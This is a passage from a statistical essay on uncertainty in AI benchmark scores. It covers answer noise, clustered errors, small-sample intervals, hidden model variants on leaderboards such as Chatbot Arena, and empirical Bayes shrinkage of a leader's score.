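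Turning the randomness down does not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, one agent's score in the Bjarnason study still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the hardware and software that run models introduce small numerical differences. Miller also objects in principle, using the example of true/false tasks on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a normal temperature, one third of the variance comes from the tasks and two thirds from the answers. At zero, the model gets each task either always right or always wrong, so the same total variance now comes entirely from the tasks, and repeated runs cannot reduce it. Wang saw much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where lowering the temperature moved noise from answers to tasks and left the total unchanged.

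Answer noise is worst on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small reasoning models on mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its standard deviation was only 0.3 points over three runs. The developers of Open-RS, a set of models built by training this one further, had reported gains of 10–15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they repeated the tests. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME.

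Averaging several answers per problem reduces noise, but scores can still vary by several points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three scores for Qwen3-1.7B on one competition were 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%, even though each averaged eight answers per problem. The average over four competitions varied much less, from 34.0% to 35.3%, as expected, because averaging over more tasks reduces noise. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that on the 2025 AIME, even the results of two sets of five runs can differ.

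### Related tasks

Benchmarks often contain several tasks about the same text, or many variants of the same problem. A model that misunderstands the text may fail every task about it, so those tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

The ordinary standard error squares each task's deviation from the average score and adds up the squares. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each group, then squares the group totals:

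clustered SE² = (sum of squared group totals)/N²

If the results within a group are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the two methods agree. If the results within a group are identical, each group counts as one observation. A comparison of two models uses the same calculation on their task-by-task differences.

Miller applied both methods to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, it rose by 10%.

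When tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation r, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times what it would be for independent tasks. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a small model's score rose from 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates to 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were hardly wider with the ten templates, and they contained the true value only 51% of the time.

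Clustering fails when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to clustering standard errors, gave 85% coverage with ten templates. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two code repositories, the equivalent coverage was 53%, and with one repository it was zero, because one group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimated r from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals by the factor above, which restored coverage to 93–98%.

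### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the random error in the score follows a bell curve. A model that passes 27 of 30 tasks gets an interval from 79% to 101%. If it passes all 30, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though the model might still fail other tasks.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true score by simulating benchmarks of 3 to 100 tasks for models whose true scores were known. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using a bell curve for large samples. Even with 100 tasks, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short. The simulated true scores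 were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, including the extremes, where a bell curve fits worst.

For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²))/(1 + z²/N)

For 27 passes out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely works about as well. In one set of tests on small benchmarks with paired or clustered results, only the Bayesian methods gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

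### Noise that more tasks cannot reduce

A training seed sets the random choices made in training, such as a model's starting weights. A buyer gets one finished model, so the seed's effect is part of the product. For a researcher who claims that a new training method is better, that effect is noise, and the researcher must show that the gain exceeds the difference between two training runs with the same method. Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that random choices of data and starting weights, along with the choice of training settings, can change which machine-learning method wins. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds. On one benchmark, the differences were significant more often than chance would allow, so the seed had changed the models' true scores. On another, the differences were significant less often than expected.

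Prompt wording and answer format can also favor one model over another. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that changing the order of the options in multiple-choice tests, or the way of reading off a model's choice, moved models by up to eight places. Pairing cannot cancel such effects when they differ between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions lose accuracy without their usual prompt format, while some models without that training may do better without the format. Evaluators can measure this noise by giving both models several reasonable prompts and recording how much the gap between them varies. Searching for the best prompt instead adds tries, which give luck more chances to raise a score.

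Many benchmarks use another language model as a judge to grade answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why ignoring the choice of judge does more harm as a benchmark grows. Suppose this choice typically shifts a score of 75% by one point. With 500 tasks, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true score about 92% of the time. With 50,000 tasks, the interval would be ten times narrower but the choice of judge would shift it just as much, so it would contain the true score only 29% of the time. Messing found the same drop in coverage in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing also found typical reported standard errors to be 40–60% too small.

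Hardware also affects scores, especially for agents, which can run out of time or memory. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six computing allowances, and *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores differed by six points between the largest and smallest. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that allowances up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes, while larger ones helped agents solve more tasks. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

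Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one small model's AIME score vary by up to eight points across five computing clusters, even though each score averaged ten runs. Some of that variation came from answer noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of six points, five ten-run averages will typically span more than four points even when the machines have no effect. To keep machine effects out of a comparison, Krishnamachari advises running both systems on the same machines, in random order.

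Faulty tasks are a separate problem because they bias scores the same way on every run. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents.

### How many tasks a gap needs

Kotawala calculates how many tasks a benchmark would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap in a test at the 5% level:

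tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the task-by-task differences/gap²

The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. For models A and B, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1196/0.02², or about 2,350 tasks. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has at least that many tasks for the gap in question, which is equivalent to a z of at least 2.80. With 500 tasks and the same variance, the gap must be at least 4.3 points to be resolved. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, so the required gap would be about 12 points for single runs.

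Kotawala applied the test to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing every pair on four benchmarks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The test left 11 of the 40 gaps unresolved.

| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved | Median of tasks needed/tasks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1–2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2–5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
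| 5–15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, and it does not show that the models are equal. The calculation also uses the observed gap, which luck may have enlarged. Benchmark designers should instead use the smallest gap that would matter to their users.

Ignoring the pairing would have overstated the number of tasks required by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is paired. It is also easy to underestimate the number of tasks. Some common calculators give the number per model for an unpaired test, and multiplying that by 1 − ρ gives only about half the tasks needed. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, this gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

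Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbors were unresolved, even with 12,032 tasks. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups of related tasks, six gaps were unresolved. This grouping also raised the number of tasks needed to resolve the fourth-placed model's 6.6-point lead over the fifth from 432 to 13,621, because the lead varied so much between subjects.

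The higher count is right only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects. Qiu shows with MATH-500 that grouping tasks by subject and difficulty can greatly widen the error bars, but the extra noise disappears if every version of the benchmark keeps the same mix. The count of four is therefore the better guide for a buyer whose work has the same mix of subjects as MMLU-Pro.

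## Counting the tries, declared and hidden

The standard errors in the previous section apply when someone chose the two models to compare before seeing their scores. A model picked as the best of many tries needs a larger lead to be equally convincing, and the size of that lead depends on the number of tries. A leaderboard cannot show how many tries there were, because it lists only the entries that developers chose to publish. If a company scores 27 variants and publishes only the best one, its customers see a single try.

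Developers can test many more models than they publish. For the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of models before release. Developers also try repeatedly in public. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) counted 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organizations to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models. The organizations averaged six submissions each, and about 3% had submitted at least 27 models. Outsiders don't know how many more models these organizations scored privately.

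### Keeping a log of tries

Only the developer can count the tries reliably, and only by recording them along the way. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a finance study that tested whether language models that read company news can predict share prices. From the first analysis on, they recorded every variant they evaluated in a ledger whose entries they could not change or delete. They also logged every look at the data reserved for the final test.

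Their results show why such a ledger is useful. The correlation between their main model's predictions and the day's price moves fell from 0.065 in the last round of validation to 0.020 in the final test. Some trading conditions they had picked for strong validation results, with returns as high as 6.8 times their volatility, also failed in the final test.

An equivalent log for an AI benchmark would have one entry for every try, even a small prompt change that the developer later dropped. A rerun after a disappointing score counts as a try, but a run that crashed before producing a score does not. Each entry should give the date, the benchmark version, the score and the result on every task. The number of entries gives K, and the task results show how strongly the variants' errors are correlated. The log should also record why the developer made each variant, so that a reader can tell whether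 the developer chose all the candidates in advance or built each one in response to the previous score. This matters for the corrections below.

### Setting the bar above zero

Investors need the count to judge backtests, which show how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. A researcher can run thousands of backtests and publish the best. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for this. An ordinary Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the Treasury bill rate, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The usual test compares it with zero. Bailey and López de Prado instead compare it with the ratio that the best of N strategies should reach if none of them has any skill:

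bar = √V × ((1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)))

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the tries, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (0.577), and e is 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. The part after √V approximates the expected maximum of N draws much better than the √(2 ln N) shortcut does.

For N = 27, the two normal values are 1.79 and 2.21, so the expected maximum is 0.423 × 1.79 + 0.577 × 2.21, or 2.03. The exact figure is 2.00. If the strategies differ only by luck, √V is the standard error of a single try, and the bar is about 2.0 standard errors above zero. The best of 27 useless strategies therefore scores, on average, high enough that it would count as statistically significant if it were the only one tested.

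The last step turns the distance from the bar into a probability:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − bar) × √(T − 1)/√(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4))

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Skewness describes how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis describes how often extreme returns occur. Strategies that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot get a larger standard error.

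For a strategy with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over 60 months and normally distributed returns, the formula gives 99% against a bar of zero. If the strategy was the best of 27 whose ratios had a standard deviation of 0.13, the spread that luck alone would produce, the bar rises to 0.26 and the result drops to 61%, far below the usual requirement of 95%. The calculation needs V as well as N, so it can't be done from a log that records the number of failures but not their scores.

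On a leaderboard, a model's lead over a baseline replaces the Sharpe ratio. If 27 independent variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, there is a 50% chance that at least one will lead it by more than 1.96 standard errors. The best will lead by more than 2.9 standard errors only 5% of the time, so 2.9 is a natural threshold for a 5% test. A deflated Sharpe ratio of 95% is stricter and requires a lead of about 3.7 standard errors, because the lead must exceed the expected maximum by another 1.64.

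### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of hidden tries comes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, a group then called LMArena, convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model rated 100 points higher should win 64% of its battles, and one rated 10 points higher should win 51.4%.

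Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, searched for unreleased models on LMArena. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles with an automated script that asked each model to identify itself. LMArena discards votes after a model has revealed its identity, so the script did not distort the ratings. Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

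The models' answers are imperfect evidence for these identifications. Some Meta variants gave only one or two usable answers, and LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model. But most of the 27 variants named Meta or Llama at least ten times, and LMArena did not dispute the count.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of private testing by simulating a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and looking at the highest rating that testing would find. In the revised paper, testing 20 variants raises the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary box still lists a gain of 100 points for ten variants.

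They also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected most of the criticism. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also disputed figures on open models' share of the leaderboard and on the benefits of training on Arena data, but those figures concern access and tuning rather than luck.

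The team disputed the size of the advantage on several grounds. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it said that the original simulation had not used the Bradley–Terry model but had drawn ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked, and that this width determined the result. The team added that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. Its own simulation, which started from real Arena data, put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and new votes would then shrink that gain toward zero. The team attributed the difference between the two identical models to ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

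### How much of the gain was luck?

The size of the luck follows from the number of votes. Against an equally good opponent, a model's win rate after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each rating point changes the win rate by 0.144 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives:

standard error of a rating = 347/√n

After 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants should therefore score about 14 points above its true rating (2.25 × 6.3), and the best of 27 about 13 points above. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for 50 variants in their appendix because they use the shortcut √(2 ln N) in place of 2.25. All of these figures are fairly close to LMArena's 11 and far from 100.

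The larger figures come from assuming that the variants really differ. In one example, Singh and colleagues give the variants' true ratings a standard deviation of 20 points. We can then use the first section's formula for splitting a winner's lead into capability and luck to calculate how far the best of 50 variants should be above the family's average after 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Expected lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
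|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

With a standard deviation of 20, the winner leads by 47 points, but only four of those points are luck. So LMArena was right that the simulation mostly measured real differences in quality, and that the result depended on the width of the bell curve. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as a bias that more votes would not remove. That is true of the advantage over a rival that could test only one variant, but for someone who wants to know how good the released model is, only the amount in the last column is an error.

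The error is still big enough to matter. Four models fitted into the 17 points between the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, so a lucky gain of 10 to 14 points can move a model up several places. The published intervals for those copies imply a standard error of about 11 points each, which the formula gives for roughly 1,000 votes. The 17-point gap was only 1.1 standard errors of the difference, as LMArena said. But a developer who could publish either rating would choose 1,069, and always choosing the higher of two identical copies would add about six points on average. Overlapping intervals show that the copies may be equally good, in which case the developer gains only from luck. The 38-point gap between the two larger models was about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well.

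The bias from luck disappears immediately if LMArena rates the winner only on votes cast after the choice. If the old votes still count, new votes only dilute the bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of it, or about 8.6 of the 14 points. After 27,000 new votes, 1.4 points remain.

Less noisy scoring also reduces how much luck can raise the best score. Messing found in Arena data that averaging over several AI judges and instructions cuts the possible gain from testing many variants by about 43%. According to Yang and Chen, the gain falls from 56 rating points to 32 for 27 variants.

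LMArena's defense of choosing the best variant also depends on the public getting the model that won, which did not happen with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard had been customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the version that people could download. A high rating for the customized model could have been entirely accurate and still have given users no information about the model they were getting.

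### What the Arena changed

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the Arena's original operator, published a policy that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously and see the results privately, together with up to 20% of the votes. Private testing was therefore no secret, as LMArena said, but the policy had not spelled out that developers could test many variants at once. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does.

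LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The threshold of ten is lenient, because the best of ten identical variants still gains 9.8 points after 3,000 votes, about two thirds as much as the best of 50.

Later rules address the problem that Llama 4 exposed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model available on the site before its official release gets a preliminary score until that release. The developer must confirm in writing that the pre-release and released versions are identical. Under the policy last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), the site removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version turns out to differ. These rules help ensure that a rating belongs to the model people can use,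 but readers can't tell from them how many other variants the developer tried.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

A reader who doesn't know how many variants a developer tried can instead calculate, as Yang and Chen do, how many hidden variants it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. If the answer is 200, the missing log of tries hardly matters, but if it is three, the lead is weak evidence without that log.

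Their method starts with the published lead over a fixed rival, divided by its paired standard error, which gives z. It then assumes the worst case, in which every variant the developer tried was exactly as good as the rival and the published one was simply the luckiest. The leads of the different variants are correlated, because the variants resemble each other and because each lead subtracts the same rival's score. If two variants have error correlation ρ(w) with each other and ρ(b) with the rival, the correlation between their leads is:

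r = 1 − (1 − ρ(w))/(2 × (1 − ρ(b)))

When ρ(b) is 0.5, about the average that Yang and Chen measured between models from different developers, r is simply ρ(w). The chance that the best of k equally good variants leads by more than z is then:

P = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))^k]

H is a standard normal draw representing the luck that all the leads share. For any given H, the rest of each variant's luck is independent, so the probability that all k leads stay below z is the kth power of the probability that one does. Averaging over H then accounts for the shared luck. The largest k that keeps P at or below 5% is the number of hidden variants the lead can withstand.

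That number depends on how correlated the variants are, which outsiders cannot observe either. Yang and Chen therefore report a curve that gives the number for each possible correlation, and they leave readers to decide which correlations are plausible.

### Why similar variants count as fewer tries

Ten copies of a model that always pass and fail the same tasks count as one try at a lucky score, while ten unrelated models count as ten. Variants of one model fall in between, and Yang and Chen define their effective number as the number of independent tries that would require the same z. The results for 27 variants and a rival with ρ(b) of 0.5 are as follows.

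| Correlation between variants | z required at the 5% level | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |

The rough rule ρ + (1 − ρ) × k comes close to these figures, giving 16, 12, 9 and 5 for the four middle rows. The equivalent number of independent variants is smaller if we measure only the average inflation of the winner's score, because shared luck can push a whole family past a threshold but adds nothing to that average. With a correlation of 0.71, the best of 27 variants is inflated on average by as much as the best of four or five independent ones.

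This calculation must use the lowest correlation between any two variants in the family, because an average can mislead. If 26 variants are nearly identical and one is very different, the average correlation is high, but the different one still gives the family a second chance to score well by luck.

The correlation must also be measured between the scores that determine the ranking, which is easy to get wrong when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. When they gave the two benchmarks equal weight, as the Open LLM Leaderboard does with its six benchmarks, it was 0.46.

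The difference comes from GSM8K, the smaller benchmark. It supplied only 9% of the questions but 91% of the variance in the combined score, because a benchmark with about a tenth as many questions has about ten times the sampling variance. The variants' errors had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. The pooled correlation of 0.90 mostly reflects MMLU, even though luck in the ranking mostly comes from GSM8K. Anyone who used the pooled figure would count 27 such variants as about four independent tries, when the right number is about 17.

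The 0.46 correlation assumes that other versions of the benchmark would keep the same mix of subjects. When Yang and Chen also let the mix of MMLU subjects vary, the variants' scores went up or down together depending on the subjects included, and the correlation rose to 0.92. As with the error bars for related tasks, a buyer whose work has a fixed mix of subjects should use the lower figure.

The correlation also depends on the training method. In four larger families of 10 to 20 variants, the typical correlation between ranked scores was 0.52 to 0.58 when Yang and Chen trained the variants on example answers, and 0.81 when they trained them on preferences between pairs of answers, which changed the model much less. In 12 families that outside developers published, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the lowest for any pair was 0.57.

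Chatbot Arena is at the other extreme. Different visitors test different variants with different prompts, so the variants share almost no luck. Yang and Chen estimated correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for pairs of models from the same developer, which is close to zero given the margin of error. On the Arena, 27 hidden variants therefore count as roughly 27 separate tries, and the calculation of 13 or 14 points reasonably treated their luck as independent.

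### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' results on 28,659 questions. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than the nearest lower-ranked model from another developer. Before any correction for hidden tries, 391 of the 394 failed a one-sided test at the 5% level. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors.

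This is partly to be expected with 395 models in one ranking, since neighbors are bound to have similar scores. The leaderboard could still separate a model near the top from one in the middle. But hidden tries are a secondary problem for most claims about neighboring ranks, because ordinary noise already makes those claims unreliable.

The correction can change the outcome only for claims that pass the ordinary test. The top-ranked model led its rival by about one percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors. How many hidden variants it would take to make this lead statistically insignificant depends heavily on how similar the variants were.

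| Lowest correlation between hidden variants | Hidden variants the top lead can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 17 |
| 0.71 | 30 |
| 0.86 | 165 |

At a correlation of 0.56, the lead would hold up if the developer had tried 17 variants but not if it had tried 27. With 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69 for the lead to hold up. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tries and needs no assumption about correlation, the lead would hold up for at most 11 tries.

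These numbers treat the standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, but both are estimated from the winner's own results, so luck may have affected them too. With the strictest allowance for this, the lead survives only seven hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42 and eight at 0.56. To survive 27, it would need a correlation of 0.85. Every family that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores had at least one pair with a correlation below that.

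The results for other leads were clearer. At a correlation of 0.56, the third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors failed once the developer was assumed to have tried three variants. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every version of the test with 27 hidden variants. The second-placed model on the first version was so similar to its rival that the method could not be used at a correlation of 0.56, but its lead of 3.26 standard errors passed the Bonferroni test.

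The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tried that many. Yang and Chen measured correlations only in public models and in small families they trained themselves, so the variants inside a leading AI company could be more alike or less alike than those. Failing the test leaves a claim unproven but does not disprove it. Passing shows that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one. The test also limits to about 5% the overall risk of approving a published model that is no better than the rival.

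The method also requires the developer to have fixed its list of variants before seeing any benchmark results. If the developer tuned its variants to the test instead, the 5% guarantee doesn't hold, even if it honestly reports how many it tried.

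## Estimating the leader's true score from the spread of the field

A buyer who accepts that the leader was partly lucky still needs a number to plan around. If the top model scored 80%, its true score is probably lower. The other models' scores help to estimate how much lower, because they show how much models of this kind really differ.

### Shrinkage

Suppose that the contenders on a benchmark average 74%, their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. For now, treat their luck as independent. Luck has nothing to do with capability, so the two variances add up to the observed one:

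observed variance = true variance + luck variance

9 = 5 + 4

The best straight line for predicting true scores from observed ones has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the observed variance. An observed score is a true score plus unrelated luck, so the covariance is simply the true variance:

shrinkage factor = true variance/observed variance = 5/9

On average, then, five ninths of a model's distance from the field's average is real. The leader is six points above the average, which gives:

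estimated true score = 74 + 5/9 × 6 = 77.3%

The other 2.7 points are the estimated effect of luck. If the true scores follow a bell curve, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(5 × 4/9), or 1.5 points, so the leader's true score probably lies between 74.4% and 80.3%.

Shrinkage also raises scores below the average. It keeps the models in the same order if their standard errors are equal, but otherwise the order can change. With the same true variance of 5, a score of 80% with a standard error of 3 points shrinks to 76.1%, and a score of 78% with a standard error of 1 point shrinks to 77.3%, so the second model ranks higher.

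The field also has to be large enough for its spread to be measured reliably. With 20 contenders, the observed variance of 9 is uncertain by about 3 in either direction, so the estimate of the leader's true score ranges from roughly 76% to 78%.

Shrinkage can help even if the models' true scores don't follow a bell curve. The James–Stein estimator, a standard shrinkage method, has a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores when there are at least three independent scores with equal, normally distributed noise. *Rethinking Mean Square Error* (2024) gives an example with 14 estimates and a raw total error of 14. Shrinkage reduces the error to 2.0 if every true value equals the value the estimates are shrunk toward, but only to 12.5 if every true value is 2.5 standard errors away from it. Only the total is guaranteed to improve, so shrinkage can still make the estimate for one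 exceptional model worse.

The formula makes no separate adjustment for the leader having come first. Senn (2008) discusses this as Dawid's selection paradox. A Bayesian estimate does not change when someone picks the largest value, because it already allows for high scores being partly luck. But this works only if the field is representative. If every developer publishes only its luckiest variant, the field's average is also too high, and shrinking the leader's score toward that average leaves the excess in place.

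### Empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula

A Bayesian estimate combines a model's score with a prior, which describes how true scores are distributed before anyone sees that model's result. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the field itself. The calculation above did this with a bell curve, but Tweedie's formula works for a prior of any shape, provided that the noise is normal:

estimated true score = observed score + standard error² × slope of the log density at that score

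The density is how closely packed the models are at each score. If far more models score just below 80% than just above it, a model at 80% is more likely to be a lucky one from below than an unlucky one from above. The density is falling there, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. For a bell curve with a variance of 9, the slope at 80% is −6/9. Multiplying by the squared standard error, which is 4, gives −2.7 points, the same correction as before.

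Robbins published the formula in 1956 and credited it to Tweedie, although *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) traces it to Dyson in 1926. Bradley Efron revived it to correct selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). In *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014), he applied it to a comparison of gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. The most extreme gene was 5.29 standard errors from zero, and the formula reduced this to 4.09.

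To estimate the density, geneticists divide the range of scores into equal bins, count the results in each and fit a smooth curve, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains. This works well with thousands of genes, but a leaderboard may have only 20 comparable models, and the formula depends on the curve's slope at the leader's score, where there is only one model. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) adds that the fitted curve must be one that some prior plus normal noise could have produced. Otherwise, the leader's estimate can even fall below the runner-up's when both have the same standard error. With a few dozen models, a bell curve is usually more practical.

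### Choices that change the answer

The estimate of 77.3% depends on three assumptions, and changing any of them can move it by a point or more.

| Assumption | Estimate for a leader at 80% |
|---|---|
| Original example | 77.3% |
| Compare with the whole board, which averages 60% with a spread of 12 points | 79.4% |
| True scores spread evenly over a range, with the same average and variance | 76.8% |
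| Nine models in ten have a true score of 73.3% and one in ten has 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Half of each score's luck variance is shared by all the models | 78.7% |

The estimate depends on which models count as comparable, which Efron calls the question of relevance. Including many old and small models widens the spread, which makes luck look negligible even if the best models are nearly equal. Using only the top ten scorers is also wrong, because luck helped to put them there. It is better to choose models by features known before the test, such as release date, size or price. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) builds such features into the formula by using the density of scores among units with similar characteristics.

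The third and fourth rows have the same average and true variance as the original example and differ only in the shape of the distribution. In the fourth row, a score of 80% almost certainly comes from the stronger group, so the best estimate of the true score is slightly higher than 80%. Shrinkage that assumes a bell curve would wrongly take three points off a real breakthrough.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) tested the bell-curve assumption on neighborhood estimates of how well children from poorer families do as adults. The paper simulated picking the top third of neighborhoods in each of 50 US areas. Empirical Bayes shrinkage usually gave the smallest typical errors, and its median bias ranged from −1.2 to +0.3 percentile points, compared with +0.7 to +1.9 for the raw estimates. Its 95% intervals were much less reliable, containing the true value less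 than 1% of the time in one area and just over 80% of the time in the best area. Coverage was lowest on average where the bell curve fitted badly. The shrinkage estimate is therefore more trustworthy than the interval around it.

Standard empirical Bayes methods also assume independent errors, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out. On a benchmark, shared luck moves all the models together, so with an error correlation of 0.5, only half of the luck variance of 4 adds to the field's spread. The true variance is then 9 − 2 = 7, the factor is 7/9, and the leader's estimate is 78.7%. Ignoring the correlation would shrink the score too much. But shared luck also shifts the field's average, so the uncertainty in the leader's true score rises from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

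### Correcting for having won

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that needs no prior. It uses the fact that the leader's score must have been higher than the runner-up's, since otherwise a different model would have won. Suppose again that luck is independent and normal. If the leader's true score is μ, its observed score x, the runner-up's score r and the standard error σ, then:

chance of scoring above x, given a score above r = Φ((μ − x)/σ)/Φ((μ − r)/σ)

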